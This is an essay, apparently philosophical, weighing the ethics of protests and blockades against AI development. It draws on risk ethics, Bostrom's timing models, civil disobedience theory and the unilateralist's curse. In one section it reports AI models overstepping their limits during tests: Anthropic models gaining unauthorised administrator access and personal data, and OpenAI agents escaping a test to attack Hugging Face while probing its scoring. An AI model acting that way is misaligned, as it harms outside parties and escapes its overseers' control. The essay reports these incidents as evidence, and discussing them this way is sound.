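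AI development does worse on this test than driving. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) recommends sorting people by whether they bear a risk, benefit from it or make the decisions, and then looking for troubling combinations. The founders of an AI company do all three. A farmer in Malawi who has never used a chatbot bears the same risk of extinction but has no say in it. He may benefit one day, for example from a malaria vaccine, but no system guarantees this.

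Most countries also make drivers carry insurance so that they can pay for the harm they cause. Similar insurance may be impossible for AI. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic warned investors that a catastrophe could be too large for any single insurer to cover, and perhaps for the whole insurance industry.

Developers could make the arrangement fairer, for instance by accepting liability for accidents, sharing their profits widely or giving the public a say in which risks they take. Hansson's test is therefore a good basis for demanding better terms. It supports a demand to stop development only if no terms would be fair. That is plausible if the chance of extinction is high, but much less plausible if it is tiny.

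### Does caution favour slowing down?

The expected value of a blockade depended on a probability that nobody knew. The precautionary principle is meant to avoid this problem. It holds, roughly, that people shouldn't wait for scientific certainty before acting against a serious threat.

That is too vague to settle much, so the philosopher Stephen Gardiner defended a restricted form in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006). Gardiner borrowed from Rawls the idea of choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, and recommended it only under four conditions:

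- Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- People care relatively little about what they could gain beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
- The other options have outcomes that people could hardly accept.
- The outcomes under consideration are realistic, so that people don't have to guard against every threat that someone can imagine.

AI seems to meet the first condition, since well-informed people give wildly different estimates of the danger. An expert's confidence doesn't remove the problem because, as Hansson argues in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, the possibility that the experts are wrong may be a dominant part of the risk for everyone else. Extinction clearly meets the third condition, and whether it is realistic depends on the evidence.

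The second condition is the hardest to meet. A healthy 30-year-old might not mind waiting another decade for better medicine, but for someone with motor neurone disease, the cautious option guarantees only an early death.

In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein similarly argues that a strong precautionary principle forbids every option, including the precautions themselves, because every option carries some risk. For example, a regulator who holds back a new drug in case it is dangerous may cause the deaths of patients who needed it. Sunstein still supports special precautions against catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, as long as people take the precautions' own downsides into account. His objection therefore defeats the slogan "better safe than sorry", but not a principle close to Gardiner's.

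Whether slowing down is the cautious choice depends on who would bear each mistake and whether anyone could put it right.

| | Development slowed | Development not slowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Danger real** | No error, provided that people use the time to make AI safer. Some still die waiting for its benefits. | Everyone bears the error, including people who never used AI. Nobody can undo extinction. |
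| **Danger not real** | People who would have gained from AI bear the error, especially those who die waiting for a treatment. Governments can end the delay, but the deaths are permanent. | No error. The benefits arrive sooner. |

Campaigners often say that a pause, unlike extinction, can be reversed. A government can lift the policy, but it can't bring back patients who died waiting for treatments the pause delayed. Still, after a needless delay, there would be people left to notice the mistake and end it. The table also assumes that slowing development works as intended. If a pause merely pushed development into secret military laboratories, the world could suffer the harms of delay and still face the danger.

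### The case for hurrying

The most forceful argument against a long delay comes from Nick Bostrom, a philosopher whose book *Superintelligence* (2014) did a lot to make people afraid of AI. His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill you, and rejects the common comparison to Russian roulette. About 62 million people die every year, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

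Bostrom starts with a very simple model. Suppose that people now have 40 years left to live on average. If superintelligence goes well, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. Where *x* is the chance that it goes badly, launching superintelligence today increases life expectancy when

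(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below about 97%.

That threshold depends heavily on how many years the medicine adds to people's lives. If superintelligence added only 20, the threshold would be one in three by the same calculation. Nolan reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, which is still below that lower threshold.

The choice isn't really between now and never, so Bostrom also asks how long it is worth waiting for AI to become safer. In the basic version, the best waiting time is

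*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

Here *p* is the risk of catastrophe if the launch happens today, and *r* is the rate at which safety work reduces it. People's yearly risk of death is *m*₀ before the launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ after a successful one (1 in 1,400). If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, launching immediately is best under the model.

If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the formula gives a best wait of zero when today's risk is 10%, about eight months when it is 20%, and a little over nine years when it is 50%. Waiting is worthwhile only while a year of safety work saves more lives, on average, than ordinary illness and ageing take in a year. At a 10% risk, the first year of work lowers the risk by one percentage point, which is less than an average person's 2.5% chance of dying that year.

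More elaborate versions allow for people who dislike gambling with their lives or who care less about the distant future. In these, the best delay is usually longer, but seldom by decades. Bostrom also expects safety work to go fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. He therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", moving quickly until they can build superintelligence, then perhaps pausing for a few months or years before they fully release it. This supports a later and shorter pause than PauseAI wants.

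Delay means lost income as well as lost lives. As a hypothetical example, if AI would have raised economic growth from 3% to 5% a year, a five-year delay would leave incomes about 9% lower than they would otherwise be. Poor people would feel this most. Bostrom thinks old, sick or poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so a society that gives priority to the worst off has an extra reason to hurry. This should trouble young, well-off protesters, because they have less to gain from an early launch than the people a delay would hurt most.

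The campaign could also do damage. If people pause AI development too early and nothing happens, they may refuse to pause it later, when it would help. A government could exempt its armed forces from the pause, or build a surveillance system to enforce it. A temporary pause might become permanent.

This is a serious argument, but a surgery patient chooses whether to have the operation, whereas the developers of superintelligence would be choosing for eight billion people, many of whom would refuse. Even if the gamble is good for the average person, Estlund's question about what gives the company the authority to decide still needs an answer. Old and young people also have different interests in the timing, as Bostrom accepts, so no single date would be best for everyone.

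The simple model also compares only average years of life. Bostrom notes that its risk of catastrophe can equally stand for the share of humanity that dies. Read this way, the model implies that it would be better to kill 97% of people so that the other 3% could live for 1,400 years, because the average would be 42 years (3% of 1,400) rather than 40. Hardly anyone would accept this. A defender could say that the original gamble is fairer because everyone shares the same fate, but it is still odd for the two to rank as equally good.

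Bostrom also deliberately counts only people who are alive now, so the paper gives no weight to the future generations that extinction would prevent. The benefits he counts come from superintelligence, but weaker AI might deliver some of them. Ban RSI's rule, for example, would still let companies build stronger models for medical research. Bostrom says that the analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. It does show that campaigners can't ignore the benefits lost through delay, and that those who want a long pause need to believe that the risk is high, that safety work is slow, or that future people count for a great deal.

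### Harms that have already happened

Protesters often mix present harms with future ones. Wynd Kaufmyn, a member of Stop AI, spoke to Democracy Now! from jail while serving two weeks for blocking OpenAI's doors. In the interview, *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It’s an Adversary Threatening Humanity*, Kaufmyn warned that AI may take control and kill everyone, then complained about surveillance, lost jobs, suicides and Israel's use of AI in Gaza. These claims need very different amounts of argument to support them.

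Four of Anthropic's models, for example, have already gained unauthorised access to real outside systems during tests of their hacking skills, according to Mills (2026) in *Anthropic's IPO filing outlines AI's extraordinary risks*. One model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more login details, changed settings and accessed someone's personal information. Anthropic said it found no evidence that the models had pursued goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight.

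In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Democracy Now! that a swarm of agents had spent months plotting an escape, though he said the damage was very small. METR (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, but that they mainly seemed to be trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

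People can object to these incidents without a theory of superintelligence. The companies exposed outsiders to a danger, and the harm followed. The victims may also struggle to get justice because, as Sokhansanj (2026) points out in *Can the Law Stop AI Hackers?*, hacking law assumes that a human intended the break-in. A protest about these incidents comes much closer to Rawls's "clear" injustice than a protest about extinction does.

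Other present harms are well documented, but people still disagree about whether they are wrongs. In 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training AI on lawfully bought books was fair use, so the authors had a stronger legal case against the piracy than against the training. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, finds no large effect on employment across the economy so far. An illustrator whose clients have switched to AI has still lost work, but a protester who says that AI is already causing mass unemployment is wrong.

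Complaints about present harms need less argument, but they also support smaller demands. A hacked company can reasonably ask for safer tests and compensation, and an author can ask for payment. Neither remedy requires a permanent ban on artificial general intelligence. The break-ins show that developers can temporarily lose control of their agents, which is some evidence about the larger danger, but they don't establish that a future loss of control would be permanent or deadly.

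### What the developers admit

The developers' own warnings are the most quotable evidence that the danger is real. Before its shares went on sale, Anthropic told investors in a filing that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that 93 of the filing's 335 pages dealt with risks, from rogue AI to losing key staff. The warning about humanity applied only to systems that people develop and run without enough safeguards and oversight. But Mills reports that Anthropic also admitted its models' abilities might "advance more rapidly" than its safety measures.

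People usually believe an admission because it hurts the speaker's interests, but this one is harder to interpret. American law requires companies to disclose risks to investors, and a company that leaves one out may be sued, so lawyers have good reason to include remote possibilities. Danger can also be good advertising, because it suggests a powerful product. The website The State of AI argues that talking about extinction carried little risk for Anthropic when it only set the company apart from its rivals, but that a securities filing is different because officers and directors have to sign it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks the company played the danger down, mentioning existential risk only briefly and treating the control of AI mostly as a routine problem. The filing might overstate or understate the danger, and it contains nothing that could be used as a probability.

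Statements by staff are a little more informative. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) describes an Anthropic researcher who quit and warned that the leading companies were "gambling with our lives". Giving up a job like that to make a point is a sacrifice. Evan Hubinger, who stayed at Anthropic and leads its alignment science, gave the estimate of more than 10% that preceded the September protest at Downing Street. According to The State of AI, he also wrote that the company does "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". That remark is better evidence than his percentage, because nobody can check the percentage, but the head of alignment science ought to know whether there is a plan.

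Campaigners should be consistent in how far they trust AI companies' statements about risk. Leahy told Democracy Now! that the companies' published risk ratings are all marketing. If so, their alarming statements might be marketing too. It is reasonable to trust a company more when it says something against its interests, but then campaigners have to show that its warning did so.

The admissions do prove that developers know about the danger. Developers therefore can't dismiss it as a fringe belief, which helps to meet Gardiner's requirement that a threat be realistic. The admissions also strengthen the complaint about consent. Brian Mulberry, an investment strategist, told Ortutay that disclosure lets people understand the risks before they decide whether to take part. Investors who read Anthropic's warning could choose not to invest, but everyone else faces the same risk to their lives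 without being able to decline it.

A developer can acknowledge a risk without admitting to a wrong, though, as a surgeon does when warning a patient that an operation might be fatal. Anthropic says it builds AI partly to make the technology safer.

### Does the forecasting record support the protesters?

Sceptics' frequent argument that dangerous AI is too far off to justify disruption today has become much weaker. Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened and concluded that nearly everyone had expected too little progress. The general public underestimated it most, along with superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events. AI experts did better but still expected too little. Company leaders expected slightly too much, and Todd suggests that anyone who took their six-month predictions to mean six to 18 months would have done well.

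Some forecasts greatly underestimated AI progress. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a mathematical problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. In September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution that its AI agents had found to one of those problems, as Live Science reports in *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026). Todd had forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it reached 94% by September.

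People who predicted fast progress were right, but that doesn't mean their warnings about extinction are probably right too. Their forecasts were about test scores, revenue and similar measures, and a model can be brilliant at mathematics without having the tendency or ability to harm anyone. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on employment and economic output by now. The record therefore shows that AI's abilities grew faster than expected while its effects on the wider economy stayed small.

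Fast progress also supports both sides of the argument. If superintelligence is close, so are the cures that Bostrom hopes for, and each month of delay does more definite harm. But safety researchers also have less time than they expected, which matters a great deal if their work needs years. The record of progress is good evidence about how soon people will have to decide, but very little evidence about which decision is right. Whether a court would call the danger imminent is a separate question.

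Ten years without a catastrophe wouldn't prove the protesters wrong, because good luck or the safeguards they fought for could explain it. This makes their fear hard to test, and the vaccine protesters could have said something similar. So campaigners who want to impose burdens on other people should say in advance what would reassure them. They might name several generations of stronger models that stay within their limits even when independent testers do everything they can to make them fail. If that happened and the blockades continued, bystanders would have good reason to stop tolerating them.

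## What right do protesters have to act for everyone else?

Estlund asked experts what made them boss, and the same question applies to the four people police arrested for blocking Anthropic's doors, since nobody elected them either. If they had shut the company down, they would have stopped a lawful activity because they thought it too dangerous, and everyone else would have had to live with their judgement.

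The democratic objection to civil disobedience is that protesters risk imposing their own political preferences on other people. The legal scholar Daniel Markovits sets out this objection in *Democratic Disobedience* (2005), though he goes on to defend some lawbreaking. Good intentions don't answer it, he argues, because benevolent people can overstep their authority too. On this view, disobedience in a democracy "carries a taint of autocracy". Other critics, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, call it a kind of blackmail by people who lost the argument.

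The objection would be stronger if AI protesters were overriding a public vote, but there hasn't been one. Still, the lack of a public decision doesn't by itself give the first group to act the right to decide for everyone else.

### Is there a right to civil disobedience?

Protesters might claim a right to break the law, much as they have a right to march. Such a right would protect them even if they acted unwisely, so opponents would have to tolerate a sit-in whether or not AI is dangerous.

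Joseph Raz denied that people in a liberal state have such a right. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, the argument is roughly:

1. A right to civil disobedience would cover causes you oppose as well as those you support.
2. It would have to come from the right to take part in politics.
3. A liberal state, by definition, already gives people enough legal ways to take part.
4. So people in a liberal state have no right to take part by breaking the law.

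Raz accepted that particular acts of disobedience could still be justified. The students who occupied the lobby below OpenAI's lobbying office may have done the right thing, but on this view they would have to defend their cause and their reasons for breaking the law. They couldn't tell an opponent to put up with the sit-in whether or not those reasons were good.

The first step seems right. If opponents of AI had this right, so would the vaccine protesters at Dodger Stadium. The third step is more doubtful, because real countries are liberal to different degrees. Bertrand Russell complained that the people who control the media give unpopular views little attention unless supporters of those views do something sensational. Kimberley Brownlee rejects the second step and derives the right from sincere conviction.

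Lefkowitz (2007), in *On a Moral Right to Civil Disobedience*, also ties the right to civil disobedience to political participation, but argues that lawful methods aren't enough. Debate has to stop so that governments can act, and the losing side can often reasonably say that it would have won with more time or money to spread its views. Lefkowitz thinks the right to participate should make the result depend as little on luck as possible while leaving the state able to do its job. People may therefore keep contesting a decision after it is made, and their duty is either to obey the law or to disobey it publicly.

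Pizzato (2018) sets out the strict limits on this right in *Civil Disobedience and the Duty to Obey the Law*. Protesters must be trying to communicate with their leaders and fellow citizens. They need a reasonable aim that they sincerely believe is just, they must not coerce anyone, and they must accept the penalty. The state can fine or jail them, but it can't condemn them merely for choosing civil disobedience. Lefkowitz (2017) defends that distinction further in *In Defense of Penalizing (but not Punishing) Civil Disobedience*.

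The right Lefkowitz defends might cover a short sit-in with a banner, but it wouldn't cover a blockade meant to keep engineers out of their offices, because that is coercive. Lefkowitz also has in mind protests that seek to change the state's laws or policies, so the right fits someone who wants a treaty better than someone who only wants Anthropic to change its plans.

Public disobedience may well make politics fairer, but people also have a duty to obey laws that everyone had an equal say in making. Pizzato points out that Lefkowitz doesn't explain why the gain in fairness outweighs this duty. Lefkowitz could reply that the value of public disobedience always outweighs the value of obedience, but that is hard to believe. Lawbreaking also introduces luck of its own. A student with a supportive family can risk arrest much more easily than an immigrant on a work visa, so the views that get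 a second hearing may be those of people who would be harmed less by a criminal record.

### Reopening a neglected question

Markovits offers protesters a different defence. Democracies need institutions that stop settled questions from being constantly reopened, since otherwise nobody could plan anything. But these institutions can also keep a question off the agenda when the public has never properly considered it. Markovits calls this a democratic deficit, and argues that no political system can correct every such deficit by lawful means. Disobedience can give a democracy the kind of shock that a stubborn person sometimes needs before they will reconsider a plan.

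One of Markovits's examples is the British Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND). In the early 1960s its leaders rejected civil disobedience because they thought it undemocratic to force a minority view on the government. Markovits thinks this was a mistake, since the debate about nuclear weapons had never reached the general public. In the 1980s CND endorsed disobedience against new NATO missiles. The missiles arrived anyway, and the Labour Party, which had adopted CND's policy of disarmament, lost the 1983 election badly. Markovits still considers the campaign a form of success, because the government had to defend its policy in public and voters could choose.

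That would be little comfort to someone who expected a nuclear war, and Markovits's conditions may similarly frustrate people who fear AI. They allow protesters to force the public to reconsider, but not to change its mind. Protesters lose their justification once the public has taken up the question, even if it decides against them. The deficit also has to be substantial. In the typical case, a policy has significant support but no major party adopts it, the mainstream press ignores it, and lawful protest makes no difference.

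AI fit this description better a few years ago than it does now. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that by the autumn of 2026, data centres had become an issue in major American races, company leaders were calling for a slowdown, and President Trump had publicly opposed one. Although Trump rejected a slowdown, he was at least considering the question. Protesters can still complain that voters had no clear way to choose a slowdown. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% of adults in the same poll said neither party could be trusted to do a good job on AI. So there may still be a deficit, but it's much smaller than the one CND faced in 1960.

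Stop AI has a further problem, because its members want a permanent ban and not just a debate. *A Right to Break the Law?* defends Raz's argument but accepts that a right to disobedience could rest on correcting democratic deficits. It warns that protesters who claim this right would have to see themselves as repairing democracy. Most people at a Stop AI blockade presumably see themselves as preventing deaths instead.

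Protesters could appeal to fundamental rights instead. Markovits accepts that protesters may coerce a government that violates those rights, and says that civil rights protesters would have been right to continue even if white Americans had openly supported segregation. Someone who believes that AI developers violate everyone's right not to face a serious risk of death could claim the same permission. But people disagree about whether developers violate that right, and this disagreement is far more reasonable than the one over segregation was.

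### Have lawful methods failed?

Both Rawls and Markovits expect protesters to try lawful methods first. Opponents of AI can vote, lobby legislators, sue, strike, complain to regulators and speak at planning hearings. Some of these methods have worked. In July 2025, after objections from state officials and campaigners, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a plan to discourage states from regulating AI for ten years. That September, California passed a law requiring the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and New York's governor signed a similar bill in December. Authors won their $1.5 billion settlement from Anthropic, and local campaigns blocked or delayed dozens of data centres.

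The movement has also had setbacks. In December 2025, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. Neither California's law nor New York's limits how powerful a model can be, and no government has agreed to PauseAI's proposed treaty.

Whether lawbreaking is a last resort therefore depends on the demand. A group that opposes a data centre can seldom say lawful methods are pointless, because councils quite often refuse permission. People who want developers to be more open have seen legislators move in that direction. Campaigners for a global pause have achieved much less, but they haven't been trying for long, and their rallies are still small.

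Many protesters believe that the industry's money has corrupted the lawful routes to change. Much of that money goes through super PACs, American groups that can spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) describes super PACs that aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push for them. The largest network, Leading the Future, got much of its money from an OpenAI executive and investors in the company.

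Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, tracked the spending, and Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises the figures:

- Leading the Future and a rival network, Public First, spent $50.7 million between them in the primaries.
- About 42% of that, $21.3 million, went on supporting or opposing one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI regulation bill in New York. He lost in June.
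- Leading the Future had spent another $7.4 million on the general election by 26 October, and its network still had $34 million in cash.
- It had also routed more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

The $50.7 million includes spending by Public First, which supports regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a group in that network in February 2026, so industry money was funding both sides. Direct lobbying costs less. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on lobbying the federal government in 2024, up from $260,000 the year before.

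Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed in November lost, including their biggest bet of the general election, in South Carolina (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Those defeats may have had little to do with AI, but they are hard to reconcile with the idea that the industry can simply buy elections. Even Bores said that the spending against him "really served to elevate the issue of AI", according to Bot Mutiny. Raya Gupta's complaint about bought elections was easier to believe in August, soon after Bores's defeat, than after November. The spending may still have frightened some legislators away from the subject, but we can't tell that from the election results.

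Rawls thought protesters could give up on lawful methods once the majority had proved immovable or apathetic. Neither word describes Americans' views on AI very well. A better reason to give up on lawful methods is lack of time. The next congressional elections are in 2028. If Amodei is right about how soon powerful AI could arrive, lawful methods could be working and still be too slow. But this supports a blockade only if blockades work faster, and there is very little evidence that they do.

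### What do the polls show?

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast, according to a September poll that Labow reports. AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago, surveyed 2,140 adults. Other polls found much the same earlier in the year, including those reported in Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) and Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, though the subject of the question varied between polls.

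| Poll, 2026 | What the question was about | Too fast | About right | Too slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, September | How fast AI technology is developing in the US | 64% | 27% | 8% |
| Pew Research Center, February | How fast AI "is advancing" | 63% | 19% | 2% |
| Fox News, January | How fast the use of AI is moving in the US | 60% | About 30% | 6% |

Another 16% told Pew Research Center that they weren't sure. In a YouGov (2026) poll from around the start of June, majorities of Democrats (71%), independents (59%) and Republicans (66%) said that AI was advancing too quickly.

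In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected. This result sounds similar, but it concerns people's expectations, and an AI enthusiast could give the same answer.

None of these questions was about protest. People who think AI is moving too fast might want a new law, a treaty, or a more cautious employer. Many people who think their taxes are too high would be furious if a neighbour blockaded the tax office. People who answer "too fast" may also have different worries from the protesters. Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. He might answer "too fast" for that reason without caring whether Anthropic trains its next model in November or January.

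The pollsters didn't ask people what they would give up for slower development, either. About half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll said promoting innovation should be a high priority for the government, and slightly fewer said the same about competing with China. Some of them presumably also said AI was developing too fast. In the experiments on disruptive protest, people often turned against protesters who used extreme tactics, so someone could easily support a slowdown and still dislike a blockade.

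Even majority support for a particular policy wouldn't establish a democratic deficit. Markovits says the political system must also have failed in how it considered the question. But when 64% of adults tell pollsters that development is too fast, developers can't treat the public's silence as consent to the current pace. Protesters who cite that figure should also be ready to give up this argument if it falls to 30%.

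### People who have no vote

Protesters sometimes claim to act for people outside the United States and for future generations. Most of the leading AI developers are based in the United States, but about 96% of the world's people live elsewhere and can't vote there, and people who haven't been born yet can't vote at all.

People have long broken the law on behalf of outsiders. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of the American Sanctuary movement, whose members illegally helped asylum-seekers from Central America in the 1980s. Those asylum-seekers wanted the help, but a farmer in Malawi who bears a risk from AI hasn't asked anyone to break the law for him and might not want them to.

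Many people in poorer countries seem more hopeful about AI than Americans are. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of people in China and 80% in Indonesia said that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% in the United States. Ipsos's online samples in poorer countries include too many educated city-dwellers, and seeing benefits in AI products doesn't mean accepting a risk of extinction. Still, a protester in San Francisco can't assume that the rest of the world agrees with her.

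Future people can't give permission, and it's harder to say what they would want. If AI left the world under a permanent dictatorship, the people born into it would have an obvious complaint. If AI killed everyone, there would be no later generations, and philosophers disagree about whether failing to bring people into existence wrongs anybody. Future people might also be grateful for medicines that AI helped invent.

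Speaking up for people is different from making decisions for them. Anyone may point out, without their permission, that a company is endangering foreigners or future generations. But someone who imposes burdens in their name is claiming to represent them, and needs a better reason than confidence about what they would want. Markovits's theory doesn't supply one, because it is about citizens who must be able to see their own country's decisions as theirs. PauseAI's proposed treaty would represent foreigners better than a blockade does, because it would give Malawi's government a say. It would do less for people whose governments don't represent them, and future people would still depend on whoever negotiated the treaty.

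### The unilateralist's curse

Even if protesters can sometimes be justified in acting for others, there is a problem when many groups can each decide to act alone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call this the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. One of their examples is Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859, thinking they could do little harm. Many other people could have introduced rabbits and hadn't, but one optimist was enough, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland.

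Imagine that 20 campaign groups are each considering a blockade that would in fact do harm, perhaps by turning legislators against a safety bill. Each group judges the plan independently and has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it a good idea. The chance that all 20 get it right is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, or about 36%. So the chance that at least one group goes ahead is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

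When each group is right 95% of the time, the chance that at least one wrongly acts would be 23% with five groups and 92% with 50. Nobody in the example is selfish or especially foolish, but the most optimistic group decides for all of them.

The 64% figure holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently. Campaigners read the same articles and talk to one another, so they tend to make the same mistakes. If all 20 groups always reached the same verdict, the chance would stay at 5%. The true figure for a movement like this is probably between the two.

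The argument applies to developers too. Suppose five companies could each release a dangerous model, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that at least one releases it is about 41%. This calculation assumes that developers are only trying to do good, but they also stand to make a lot of money, which probably makes optimistic mistakes more common.

The curse can also work in reverse, when any one party can block a good plan. If a pause needs all five companies, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting it, the pause has the same 41% chance of failing.

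Bostrom and colleagues suggest three ways to deal with the problem. The parties can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. If they can't, each can assume that it is probably the most optimistic and demand a stronger case than usual. In one version of their model, when two agents could act, each should do so only if the benefit looks larger than about half the typical error in such estimates. When four could act, the benefit should look at least as large as the typical error. Or the parties can defer to others by following the law, holding a vote, or acting only if they think they would win one.

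For protesters, this means telling allied groups about a risky plan and dropping it if most of them expect it to backfire. Rawls's third condition, that protest groups should coordinate, leads to similar behaviour for a different reason. Developers should share safety test results and agree in advance on what would make them stop. American microbiologists, who had far less money at stake than AI companies do, did something similar in 1974. They suspended research on recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety, and a conference at Asilomar in February 1975 agreed on guidelines.

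A vote among developers alone wouldn't be enough. Bostrom and colleagues point out that it can leave out people who never acquired the ability to carry out a project because they thought it was a bad idea. People who think nobody should build superintelligence don't usually found companies to build it, and likewise people who think blockades are counterproductive don't usually start groups that hold them. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the possibility that everyone affected should have a vote, but they don't settle the question.

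*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* defends unilateral action. Bostrom and colleagues themselves discuss a case that seems to support it, that of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the papers would probably have voted against the leak. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the mavericks who turned out to be right and forget the others, and that a wider vote, including the public, might have supported Ellsberg.

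Ellsberg also gave the public information it could use to make up its own mind. A whistleblower at an AI company could do the same, unless the information was dangerous. A group that tries to shut a laboratory is making the decision for the public, so the unilateralist's curse is a stronger objection to a blockade than to most leaks. It is an even stronger objection to releasing a dangerous model, because nobody can reliably recall a model once other people have copied it. Police can clear a blockade in an afternoon, although a backlash may last longer.

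Neither AI developers nor protesters would be likely to win a public vote on their actions. Polls suggest that American adults would vote against a developer going faster, and they would probably also vote against protesters blocking its doors.

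## Where does protest end and obstruction begin?

Someone who would vote against blockades might still want to protect marches, so the line between them matters. A single event can include both protest and obstruction. At the rally outside Anthropic's San Francisco office on 19 November 2026, dozens of people sat or stood in the doorway around noon. Jeffrey Ladish, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Palisade Research, said that governments should forbid dangerous development. Phoebe Thomas Sorgen, who was helping to block the entrance, said of self-improving AI, "we have to stop it", according to Focal News' *Four Arrested as Anti-AI Protesters Block Anthropic Headquarters on IPO Day* (2026).

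Ladish wanted to persuade governments, whereas Thomas Sorgen wanted to prevent a company from working. Obstruction means physically or practically preventing others from carrying on an activity. It can be legal, as when a lawful strike closes a factory, and it isn't always wrong. Many illegal protests, such as hanging a banner from a building at night, obstruct nobody.

### Five tests

Philosophers and judges rely mostly on five tests to tell protest from obstruction and to judge how serious an obstruction is:

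1. whether the protesters are trying to persuade people or to coerce them
2. whether they act in the open
3. who bears the burden
4. how long the disruption lasts
5. whether the target can still carry on.

Coercion is hard to recognise because nearly every protest puts some pressure on somebody. In 2008, climate activists occupied runways at Stansted Airport near London, and 56 flights were cancelled. The philosopher Piero Moraro argued that the activists had still respected the passengers' autonomy, because they forced people to pay attention but not to agree. He added that a choice about climate policy reflects more of who you are than a choice to board a plane. Lai and Lim (2023), in *Environmental Activism and the Fairness of Costs Argument for Uncivil Disobedience*, reply that catching a plane can matter a great deal to someone, and that learning about climate change doesn't justify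 making that person miss it.

Protesters can attract attention, impose a cost or force an outcome. A loud march forces people to notice it, but usually isn't obstruction. A boycott makes a company's policy more expensive, but the company can keep the policy and pay. Chaining a door shut is plainly obstruction, because it takes the decision away from the people inside. A cost starts to resemble obstruction when it is so high that nobody could reasonably be expected to pay it.

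Openness is a poor guide to whether protesters obstruct anyone. In *Justifying Uncivil Disobedience*, Lai (2019) counts whistleblowing as uncivil because whistleblowers plan in secret and try to avoid punishment. Yet a leak often only embarrasses a government, while an openly announced occupation of a runway can strand thousands of people. Openness still matters because people harmed by a protest can complain, sue or argue back only if they know who organised it.

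The best single test of obstruction is whether the target can still do what it was doing. If engineers walk past a hundred angry placards and sit down at their desks, the protesters haven't obstructed them. How serious an obstruction is depends partly on how long it lasts and whom it burdens. A crowd that fills a doorway for five minutes obstructs people, as does one that fills it for a week, but few people need to care about the five-minute blockage.

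Protesters may not be doing what they say they are doing. When Stop AI locked OpenAI's front doors in 2025, an organiser announced that the group would try to prevent the company from building its AI, but it was a Saturday and the offices were closed, according to KQED's *OpenAI Critic Arrested for SF Protest Ahead of Activist Group's Criminal Trial*.

### Which obstruction counts as civil?

Rawls would exclude most obstruction from civil disobedience. He saw civil disobedience as a way of appealing to the majority's sense of justice, and he thought that interfering with other people's civil liberties tends to obscure the message. He could probably accept someone who sits in a doorway to be noticed and leaves quietly when police arrive, but not someone who sits there to keep engineers out, because that person is no longer making an appeal.

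Kimberley Brownlee drops several of Rawls's requirements in *Conscience and Conviction* (2012). Protesters don't have to warn the authorities, who might stop the protest, and limited violence doesn't automatically disqualify them. But their lawbreaking must come from a sincere and serious conviction and aim to communicate their condemnation of a law or policy. Brownlee expects them to treat their opponents as people they can reason with, so a protest stops being civil when its use of force obscures its message.

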